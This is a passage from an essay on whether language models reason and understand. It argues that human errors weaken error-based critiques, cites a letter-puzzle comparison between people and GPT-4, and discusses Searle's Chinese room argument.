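People also make some of the errors proposed as signs that language models only imitate reasoning. They accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions, give false reasons for their choices and settle on unintended rules in ARC puzzles. Block adds that people misread sentences, get bored and let their attention wander. If such errors showed that a system doesn't reason, they would show that hardly anyone does. Software that people depend on may still need to be more reliable than people are, but failing to meet that standard wouldn't show that it doesn't reason.

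People, unlike GPT-4, still did well when Lewis and Mitchell altered the simplest letter puzzles and the number grids. Consistency across changes that shouldn't matter is therefore a fairer criterion than freedom from error, provided that researchers test people and models under similar conditions.

Understanding is different, because people can't demonstrate it by their behaviour either. Critics of Searle pointed out that we know other people understand Chinese only from what they do. He replied that the question is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. But most of us also rely on other people's similarity to ourselves. I know that I understand things, and other people have brains like mine, so they probably understand things too. This argument gives little support to the claim that a language model understands, because the model works so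 differently from a brain, but it doesn't show that the model lacks understanding.
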